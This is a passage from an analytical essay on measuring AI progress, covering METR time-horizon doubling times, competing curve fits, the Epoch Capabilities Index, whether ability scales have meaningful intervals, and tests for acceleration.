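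| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 3.6 hours | 17 hours |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 5.9 hours | 41 hours |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 9.2 hours | 94 hours |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 16 hours | 277 hours |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 9.1 hours | 92 hours |

The gain is larger in the second year than in the first under every estimate in the table. But the size of the second year's gain varies almost fortyfold, so a forecast of the horizon two years ahead depends almost entirely on which estimate is right.

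The measured gains did grow. The horizon on the new tasks rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a gain of less than an hour in two years. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, a gain of about 11 hours.

Doubling times also got shorter. On both sets of tasks, the estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024 are shorter than the estimate for the whole period, so the change of tasks cannot be the only reason. But the November estimate falls between the January revision's estimates of 131 and 89 days. The doubling time may have dropped once, around 2023 or 2024, and stayed roughly constant since then.

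### What the new tasks changed

In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. These changes make the trend steeper because they lower the early horizons and raise the recent ones.

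METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend. The uncertainty ranges for the doubling time since 2023 overlap widely, at 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 days on the new ones.

Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the new ones, or 5.7 and 6.5 doublings. About four fifths of the difference in doublings comes from GPT-4, whose estimated horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes in the revision. That change added only about two minutes to the absolute gain, which rose from 4.7 to 5.3 hours almost entirely because of the higher estimate for Opus 4.5. Errors in the early, short horizons can therefore distort the doubling time without noticeably changing the gain in hours.

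The tasks themselves may also partly explain the fast doublings of 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 models, letting a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with the time it takes people. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

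Leading models passed through most of this easy stretch between March 2023 and early 2025, so part of the speed-up may reflect how few difficult tasks METR had at those lengths. But the stretch ends at 30 minutes, so it cannot explain the rise from one hour to twelve hours in the following year. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

### Why long horizons are uncertain

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's twelve-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise. None of its tasks took longer than 30 hours, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

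When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve less steep, so it crossed 50 percent at a longer task length.

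A handful of tasks can affect an estimate just as much. Using only the tasks METR keeps private lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Errors in the human times probably inflate the longest horizons, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would shorten the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. In May 2026, METR measured the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

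Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Doubling times are less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in these estimates, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short if METR's testers were unusually slow or fast.

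As with estimates of training compute, an error distorts the doubling time only if it changes along the trend. For example, if METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

### Exponential curve or S-curve?

METR fitted an exponential curve, a straight line and a hyperbola to the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. A straight line would mean constant gains, so its poor fit is evidence that gains were growing. The hyperbola, which has ever-shorter doubling times, also fitted poorly, but the comparison ended before most of the fast doublings.

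METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown and because early data are not enough to estimate the ceiling, but neither reason rules out a ceiling.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's data and finds an inflection point on June 6, 2025. The curve is fitted to the time horizon itself, not its logarithm, so absolute gains should have started to shrink on that date. If the curve had been fitted to the logarithm, doublings would have started taking longer at the inflection point, but absolute gains could have kept growing long afterwards.

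The S-curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, so the longest horizons largely determined its shape. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts equally for an early model and a recent one. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable number. Ge and colleagues warn that the two curves are not directly comparable.

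Later measurements are a better test of the S-curve, and they contradict it. The best models of spring and summer 2025, around the supposed inflection point, had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on the tasks that Ge and colleagues used. The curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so it must have been around 200 minutes. METR had put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on those tasks in December 2025, before the paper came out, though the uncertainty range was wide enough to include 200. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its range, 5 hours, was well above the ceiling. In the eight months after the supposed inflection point, the horizon grew by about ten hours, several times more than in all the years before.

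Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and did not claim that their own forecast was rigorous. They also proposed another model, in which a time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. In their fit, the language model curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026.

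Some independent evidence supports the idea that reasoning drove much of the recent growth. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured the horizons of models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and found that those horizons had doubled only about once a year.

But the two-part model also underestimated later progress. Ge and colleagues expected it to stay close to METR's old exponential trend until July 2026. Even doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours would have brought the horizon to only about 11 hours by then, and Mythos Preview had already reached about 16 hours in May.

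### The slowdown expected in 2026

Early in 2026, some forecasters expected the doubling time to return from about 3.5 months to seven by the end of the year. AI companies had recently scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. It used only a small share of their computing power at first, so they could easily increase it tenfold. Once it took up a large share, it could grow only about as fast as their total computing power.

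A return to seven-month doublings would have interrupted the growth of absolute gains only briefly. Suppose the doubling time had jumped from 3.5 to seven months in February 2026, when the horizon was 12 hours. The horizon's growth would have slowed from 2.4 to 1.2 hours a month, then returned to 2.4 by September, when the horizon would have been 24 hours. By late November, the horizon would have been about 31 hours instead of 78.

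METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time suggests that growth did not slow back to seven-month doublings. But the longest horizon METR reported was 27 hours, closer to the 31 hours expected with that slowdown than to the 78 expected without it. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is one doubling about every eight months.

That calculation is weak evidence of a slowdown because it compares results on two different sets of tasks. The 27 hours come from new, harder tasks, and the 12 hours from the top of the old set, where estimates tend to be too high. If the 7-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is more accurate, the horizon doubled about every five months. METR's fitted trend deserves more weight because it uses more models, but it covers several years of releases, so it would be slow to show a slowdown that began in mid-2026.

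Over a longer period, the gain in hours still grew. The horizon rose by about 22 hours in the year to November 2026, and by at most 5.3 hours in the year before. Even if the latest figure were off by several hours, the gain would still be larger than the previous year's.

Forecasters predicted the level of the horizon fairly well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra recalls forecasting in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been too low. But in November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to Cotra's original forecast.

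A slowdown may still come if companies cannot keep adding computing power at the same rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in computing also leads to better algorithms. Because computing power and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to computing power's. If computing power grew half as fast, the horizon would take twice as long to double.

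Their result implies that the horizon would be proportional to computing power if the two growth rates are about equal, as they were over that period. If companies then added the same amount of computing power every year, the horizon would rise by the same number of hours every year, so its absolute gains would stop growing.

Whitfill and colleagues' starting assumption looks less secure since the January revision, which found that time horizons grew much faster after 2023 than before. Their model also assumes that AI cannot keep speeding up its own software development without more computing power. If either assumption is wrong, slower growth in computing power would slow the growth of time horizons by less than they calculate.

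### Real work at OpenAI and Google

METR's horizons may be a poor guide to real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research in autumn 2026. Naam calculates that AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80 percent success rate. Horizons estimated from general test scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

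Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the code they work on, while a company's researchers know their code well. On METR's own internal software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would shrink Naam's gaps to a factor of about three at OpenAI and four at Google.

The rest plausibly comes from the kind of work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, citing METR's own list of differences, that METR's tasks rarely require working with others or using a scarce resource efficiently. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated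 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A constant gap would only delay real-world progress, by about a year and a half if the gap is 33-fold and horizons double every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found some support for a constant gap, because models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

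OpenAI's figures look quite different at a success rate of 50 percent. *Research acceleration*, from OpenAI, reports that between March and October success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these rates, with each placed at the middle of its range of task lengths, gives a rough horizon for March and another for October.

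| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By this estimate, AI at OpenAI got much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable at short ones. The 80 percent figures are the less certain of the two, since they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. Still, the October figure happens to match Naam's, and the slow growth is consistent with his claim.

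Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and that reliability is the main problem with generative AI. METR has usually answered that the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar, which is true of its own tasks, but OpenAI's data suggest that they can diverge in real work. The 50 percent horizon may be more useful to someone who can easily check an AI's answer and try again, while someone who has to rely on the result needs the 80 percent horizon or an even stricter one.

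The company figures may understate progress, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to AI and may well choose harder ones as it improves. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. A change in the mix of tasks could move the overall horizon even if AI did not improve at any of them. Seven months of data from one company are too little to show that doublings are taking longer in real work, but they are enough to doubt that METR's 3.6-month doubling time applies to such work.

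## Does an absolute gain mean anything on a scale of AI ability?

An absolute gain on a scale of AI ability is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of ability, and nobody has shown that any existing scale works that way. If a model's time horizon is 12 hours and its predecessor's was 5, the gain is 7 hours, but we can't infer from this how much ability the model gained. Gains between successive models can grow on one reasonable scale but not on another.

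### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal scale*. They show who beat whom, but not by how much. The winner may have been a minute ahead of the second runner, and the second only a step ahead of the third.

On an *interval scale*, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. A rise from 10 to 15 degrees is as large as one from 15 to 20. But the zero on an interval scale is arbitrary, so ratios between values aren't meaningful. Warming from 10°C to 20°C doubles the temperature in Celsius, but the same change in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, is an increase of 36%.

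Money and hours also have a true zero, which makes them *ratio scales*. Twenty dollars is twice as much as ten, whether you count in dollars or cents.

To find out whether gains are growing, we have to compare differences, so we need at least an interval scale. We calculate growth rates and doubling times by dividing by the level, so they require a ratio scale.

Even on ratio scales, the same improvements can be growing gains by one measure and shrinking gains by another. Suppose a carmaker raises a car's fuel economy from 10 miles per gallon to 20 and then to 40. The gain grows from 10 miles per gallon to 20. But the fuel needed for a 100-mile trip falls from 10 gallons to 5 and then to 2.5, so the savings shrink from 5 gallons to 2.5. A driver with a fixed commute should care about gallons per trip, while one who wants to get as far as possible on one tank should care about miles per gallon.

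### What a change of scale can do to gains

AI has the same problem. Suppose three successive models complete 90, 99 and 99.9 percent of their tasks.

| Model | Successes per 1,000 tasks | Nines of reliability | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 1 | 10 |
| Second | 990 | 2 | 100 |
| Third | 999 | 3 | 1,000 |

The gains shrink in the second column (90, then 9), stay level in the third (1, then 1) and grow in the fourth (90, then 900). All three columns rank the models in the same order.

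A little calculus shows why this happens. Let x be the level on one scale and y = f(x) the level on another, where f always rises, so that the order stays the same. Write x′ for the pace of gains and x″ for the change in that pace. Then

y′ = f′(x) × x′

y″ = f″(x) × (x′)² + f′(x) × x″

Gains on the new scale grow when y″ is positive. Because f′ is positive, the last term has the same sign as x″, so it is positive when gains were growing on the old scale and negative when they were shrinking. The term with f″ comes from the change of scale. It is negative where the new scale squeezes high levels together and positive where it spreads them apart, and it can outweigh the other term.

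For example, let y be the logarithm of x. Then f′ is 1/x and f″ is −1/x², so y″ = x″/x − (x′/x)². If x grows exponentially at rate g, both terms equal g² and cancel, so the gains in y are constant even though the gains in x grow. Conversely, if y = eˣ, then y″ = y × ((x′)² + x″). Since x′ is the growth rate of y, this gives the earlier rule that gains grow as long as the growth rate falls by less than its own square per year.

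We can always find a scale on which progress is a straight line. Suppose we score each AI model by the date on which the best model of the time first reached its level. As long as the best models keep improving, the top score rises by one year per year, however fast they improve. If we raise 2 to the power of that score, the same progress becomes exponential. We therefore cannot tell from a ranking of models by date whether gains in ability are growing.

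Some findings hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. For example, if one company's model matched a competitor's nine months later, the lag is nine months on all of those scales.

| Question | Hours to minutes | Celsius to Fahrenheit | Any change that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model ranks higher? | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| When did AI pass a given model's level? | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
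| Are gains growing? | Same answer | Same answer | May change |
| What is the doubling time? | Same answer | May change | May change |

The size of one model's lead over another also depends on the measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones as companies spend ever more on training. They proved that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, but it can last forever on a measure without a limit, such as nines of reliability. They also point out that researchers often choose a measure because it ranks models correctly, without requiring that its differences mean anything.

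### How Epoch AI calculates its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to put AI models on a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI uses the models tested on several to work out the benchmarks' relative difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

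expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known scores. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power.

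The slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML and only about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

A single benchmark would give a very different impression of progress, as these scores published by Epoch AI show. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems, and FrontierMath is a much harder set.

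| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (with extended reasoning) | 140.6 | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (medium setting) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

The two steps are about the same size in ECI points, but the gain shrank from 62 percentage points to 18 on OTIS Mock AIME and grew from 6 to 18 on FrontierMath. These results are compatible under the ECI's assumption that scores on both tests follow the same S-shaped curve, with the models on different parts of it for each test.

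### A straight line on the ECI is exponential growth in hours

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the ECI and compared its results with METR's time horizons. They found that

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on their original scale, before the change to 130 and 150. The horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or about 0.19. On their figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart, which the ECI stretches to 20 points, so one doubling is about 4.5 ECI points. Naam gives the usual rule of thumb as about five points per doubling of the 80 percent horizon.

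If the ECI rises by the same number of points each year, the horizon therefore doubles at regular intervals, and the yearly gain in hours keeps growing. The gain in hours can grow even when the gain in points shrinks, as in this made-up example, which uses the five-point rule.

| Year | ECI | Gain in points | 80% horizon | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | – | 10 minutes | – |
| 1 | 145 | 15 | 80 minutes | 70 minutes |
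| 2 | 157 | 12 | 7 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 3 | 167 | 10 | 28 hours | 21 hours |

Growing gains on the ECI correspond to shorter and shorter doubling times for the horizon. So when Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, it is applying the stricter of the two tests of acceleration, even though it states the gains in points.

The link between points and hours is close but not exact. In the comparison by Ho and colleagues, capability accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index with additional internal tests, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports a closer fit for the 50 percent horizon. Its separate fit for the 80 percent horizon predicted 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows about 4 hours,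 which is less than half a doubling below the prediction, though METR tested an early version of the model.

Models' scores can also shift when the set of evaluations changes. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of 25. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, this slightly changed every model's score, so the link to time horizons had to be worked out again.

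### Lewis's argument that AI ability has no good y-axis

Progress looks steady on the ECI chart and explosive on the chart of hours, though both cover much the same models. In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis argued that neither chart shows the true picture, because there is no good y-axis for AI ability.

Lewis separates the test score, the skill the test measures, and the ability people care about. Loose links between them are enough for a ranking. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50 percent better, because that would require both links to be almost as strict as a law of physics.

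The ECI's equal steps come from the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. Lewis does not think using a different S-shaped curve for every benchmark would change the broad trend much, as long as it was the same curve for all of them. The assumption that all benchmarks share one shape, whether they test chess puzzles or long coding tasks, is more doubtful. Without this assumption, the scores only rank models by capability. Rescaling capability can preserve that ranking while turning growing gains into shrinking ones.

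A different problem with hours, Lewis suggests, is that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A steady rise in the difficulty of the tasks AI can do would then look like exponential growth on METR's chart. In METR's data, AI completes about 6 percentage points more of the tasks with each doubling of the horizon. This fits Lewis's suggestion but does not prove it, because there is no more reason to treat the percentage of tasks completed as the true scale of ability than there is to treat hours that way.

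Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* also says that AI researchers often design benchmarks without any formal idea of what makes a measurement valid. It recommends learning from psychology, which developed the kind of model the ECI uses. Lewis is less hopeful that psychology can help, because psychologists still have not settled whether a step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is as large as one from 130 to 145.

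### When one new version outweighs all earlier progress

Lewis's most striking example uses METR's time horizons for two versions of Claude, 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes, more than the 293 AI had gained in its entire history up to then. If every extra minute represented the same gain in ability, Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

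This is partly arithmetic, because any quantity that more than doubles gains more than its previous level. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by almost the same factor in the second quarter of 2026, so the gain was larger than the previous quarter's total revenue.

Measurement error could be another part of the explanation, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. METR got 7 hours from its private tasks alone, which would make the gain about 127 minutes, less than half of all earlier progress. The gain in the 80 percent horizon is also less dramatic, at about 40 percent of all earlier progress. But Lewis finds the same pattern between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, at both success rates and with less uncertainty, so error cannot be the whole explanation.

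The rest is odd, and it comes from treating hours as amounts of ability. Few people who used both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would say that Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by more than Opus 4.5 improved on having no AI at all. The step looks much more ordinary on a logarithmic scale, where it is only 1.3 doublings of the horizon, compared with more than six between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

This is a good reason not to treat hours as a measure of ability, but it relies on an intuition about which of two improvements was larger. Lewis accepts that people can sometimes make such comparisons. If so, the scale of ability is not completely arbitrary, because comparing two improvements is enough to tell whether gains are growing. But although people agree about extreme cases, such as comparing one new version with the whole history of computing, they disagree about whether this year's improvement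 was larger than last year's.

### Does each doubling take the same ability?

If hours are not equal steps of ability, perhaps doublings are. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in their reanalysis of METR's data. METR's method assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The two statisticians let the data decide, using the formula

log-odds of success = a − β × f(log₂ t)

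where t is the time a person needs, a is the AI model's ability and β is a positive constant. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI, and METR's method requires it to be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of several smoothly joined pieces. They allowed it to flatten but never to fall, and used the same curve for all 26 models.

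A second version of their model gave each task its own difficulty. It also accounted for similarities between tasks and for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. When an AI tried a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent.

A flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as a straight line does, so the two were compared on tasks left out of the fitting. The 79 families of tasks were divided into five groups, and each group was predicted from the other four. Both versions of the curve beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference could have been due to chance.

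The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than the next tenfold increase. A model can get through this range in a few months, and during that time the horizon's doubling time would get shorter even if ability were rising no faster than before.

Their estimates of ability, a, were almost identical to METR's original log horizons once both were on a common scale. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of hours. But this ability scale measures log-odds of success, as the ECI does more loosely. Fairly steady progress on both doesn't mean that log-odds are the right unit.

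Nobody knows what the curve looks like for much longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could turn flat or steep again for tasks longer than a day. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), no task in METR's January set with a measured human time took people longer than 18.5 hours. A rise from 12 hours to 27 could therefore require a much larger or much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 5 to 12.

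### Can we read the ECI as linear?

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index can be read as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, but neither affects whether gains are growing.

The best scores have risen in a fairly straight line over time, even though the calculation doesn't use dates, which supports this reading. Ho and colleagues also found that, within a family of models trained the same way, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This regularity makes the index useful for noticing a change of trend, but it doesn't show that the steps are equal, because the same progress could look straight or curved on another scale.

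By Epoch AI's formula, ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. On any one benchmark, the factor is the same at every level, so equal gains have a definite meaning within a benchmark but no single meaning across benchmarks. Calling a gain "impressive" is a judgment that we can't check against the data. Epoch AI also cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

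The index is therefore good evidence that AI keeps getting better at benchmarks, and reasonable evidence about changes in the doubling time of horizons. But constant gains in index points are weak evidence that gains in ability are constant.

### Can we count hours as labour?

Hours have a true zero, and employers pay for work by the hour. But doubling the length of tasks a model can do doesn't necessarily mean it can replace twice as much labour.

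But the time horizon is the length of a single task, and an employer pays for the total length of many tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon can attempt a thousand one-hour tasks. Extending its horizon to two hours mainly helps with tasks of roughly one to two hours, so the extension's value depends on how much work comes in tasks of that length.

Suppose a company has the same number of hours of work in each range of task length: one to two hours, two to four, four to eight and so on. Each doubling of the model's horizon then adds the same amount of work it can do. If the doubling time is constant, the number of hours added to the horizon each year grows exponentially, but the amount of work added each year stays the same. That amount would grow over time if more of the company's work were in long tasks and shrink if more were in short ones.

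Productivity studies suggest that the difference matters. Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software developers went from a slowdown of about 20 percent to a speed-up of about 20 percent, with many caveats. Productivity improved, but by far less than fivefold. Hours are the right unit for the length of task AI can handle, but estimating how much labour it can replace also requires a count of the tasks.

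### Do money and concrete outcomes avoid the problem?

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. The amount customers will pay for a better model measures what the improvement is worth to them, though it may not show how much more able the model is, and a dollar is the same amount at any level of ability.

Revenue also depends on many things besides ability. Anthropic's quarterly revenue gain shrank in the third quarter of 2026 partly because it had cut prices, and a shortage of computing power may have limited its sales. Revenue can also rise without any change in the model, as customers learn to use it. Growing revenue gains are good evidence that AI is becoming more valuable to its buyers, but not that its ability is improving by growing amounts.

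Naam would rather judge AI by what it achieves in real work, and thinks forecasters should become "AI empiricists". Questions about real work can be answered, unlike an argument about ability in general, but people still have to choose which outcome matters to them. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same AI and reach different conclusions about its progress, each correct for their own work. One checks its code every few hours and wants fewer errors in each stretch, so improvement becomes less and less noticeable as success approaches 100 percent. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a fixed error rate, and may see growing gains for as long as the models improve.

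In OpenAI's figures for its own researchers, AI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled to 46 percent. A manager with 100 such tasks would have got 23 more of them finished, and we can count that gain without a theory of ability. But the rate cannot pass 100 percent, so the manager would eventually have to switch to harder tasks to keep measuring progress, and a gain of 23 harder tasks is not the same amount as a gain of 23 easier ones.

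## How can a real change of pace be told from noise or a changed test?

AI progress probably sped up in 2024, at least in maths and programming, but changes in the tests may exaggerate the speed-up. To show a speed-up, the data have to bend upward on a logarithmic scale, and the bend has to still appear with a different starting date, choice of models or set of tests.

### What to compare the latest gain with

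A fixed doubling time already predicts larger gains each year, so larger gains alone don't show that growth has sped up. A time horizon that doubles every six months quadruples every year. If it rose from 1 hour to 4 in one year, it should rise by 12 hours in the next. A gain of 10 hours would mean that growth had slowed, even though it would be larger than the previous year's gain of 3 hours.

A test for acceleration has to compare the latest gain with the gain expected from the old doubling time. On a logarithmic scale or on the ECI, that means extending the old straight line.

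Doubling times have shortened for good only if later models follow a steeper trend line. A single model far above the old line isn't enough evidence, since progress may jump once and then return to its old pace.

### Epoch AI's study of four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for such a bend in four measures by fitting eight curves to each. Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several sets of maths problems and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

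| Curve fitted to the measure | What it would mean for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| One straight line | The doubling time never changed |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning and other models | A jump, then a new fixed doubling time |
| A line with at most one bend | The doubling time changed once, if at all |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Doublings shorten, but ever more slowly |
| A quadratic curve | The growth rate rises by the same amount every year |
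| A power law with a power above 1 | The growth rate rises as a power of time |
| An exponential curve | The doubling time shrinks by a fixed percentage every year |
| A hyperbola | The horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date |

Epoch AI judged all eight curves by their forecasts, so that flexible curves wouldn't have an unfair advantage. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the scores for the next six months and measured the error. Then it added one more model and repeated the process. The first ECI forecasts used only models released up to June 2024.

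The single straight line gave worse forecasts than accelerating curves on three of the four measures. The two separate lines gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast.

Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers couldn't tell a single speed-up from a continuing one. The test also involved some hindsight. The forecasts used only earlier data, but the researchers chose the eight curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known, and nobody would have drawn a separate line for those models in June 2024.

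Epoch AI analyzed the ECI again with data from September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year before reasoning models overtook them. As a rule of thumb, the time horizon doubles with every five-point gain, so it would double every 4 months at the faster pace and every 10 months at the slower one.

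In the newer data, the doubling time seems to have shortened once and then stayed about the same. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Scores rose by about 15 points a year in both intervals.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not been training them for. But the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could easily go undetected.

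The three measures that sped up mostly cover maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check. The study does not isolate the cause, because companies also began to use more computing power for each answer at about the same time.

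### Start dates, noisy points and bursts of releases

A steady trend can appear to speed up if someone picks the starting point after seeing the data. Suppose ability rises by 10 points a year, from 100 to 110, 120 and 130, but measurement errors turn the middle two scores into 113 and 117. The measured gains are then 13, 4 and 13. Someone who starts from the second score will see the yearly gain more than triple, from 4 points to 13.

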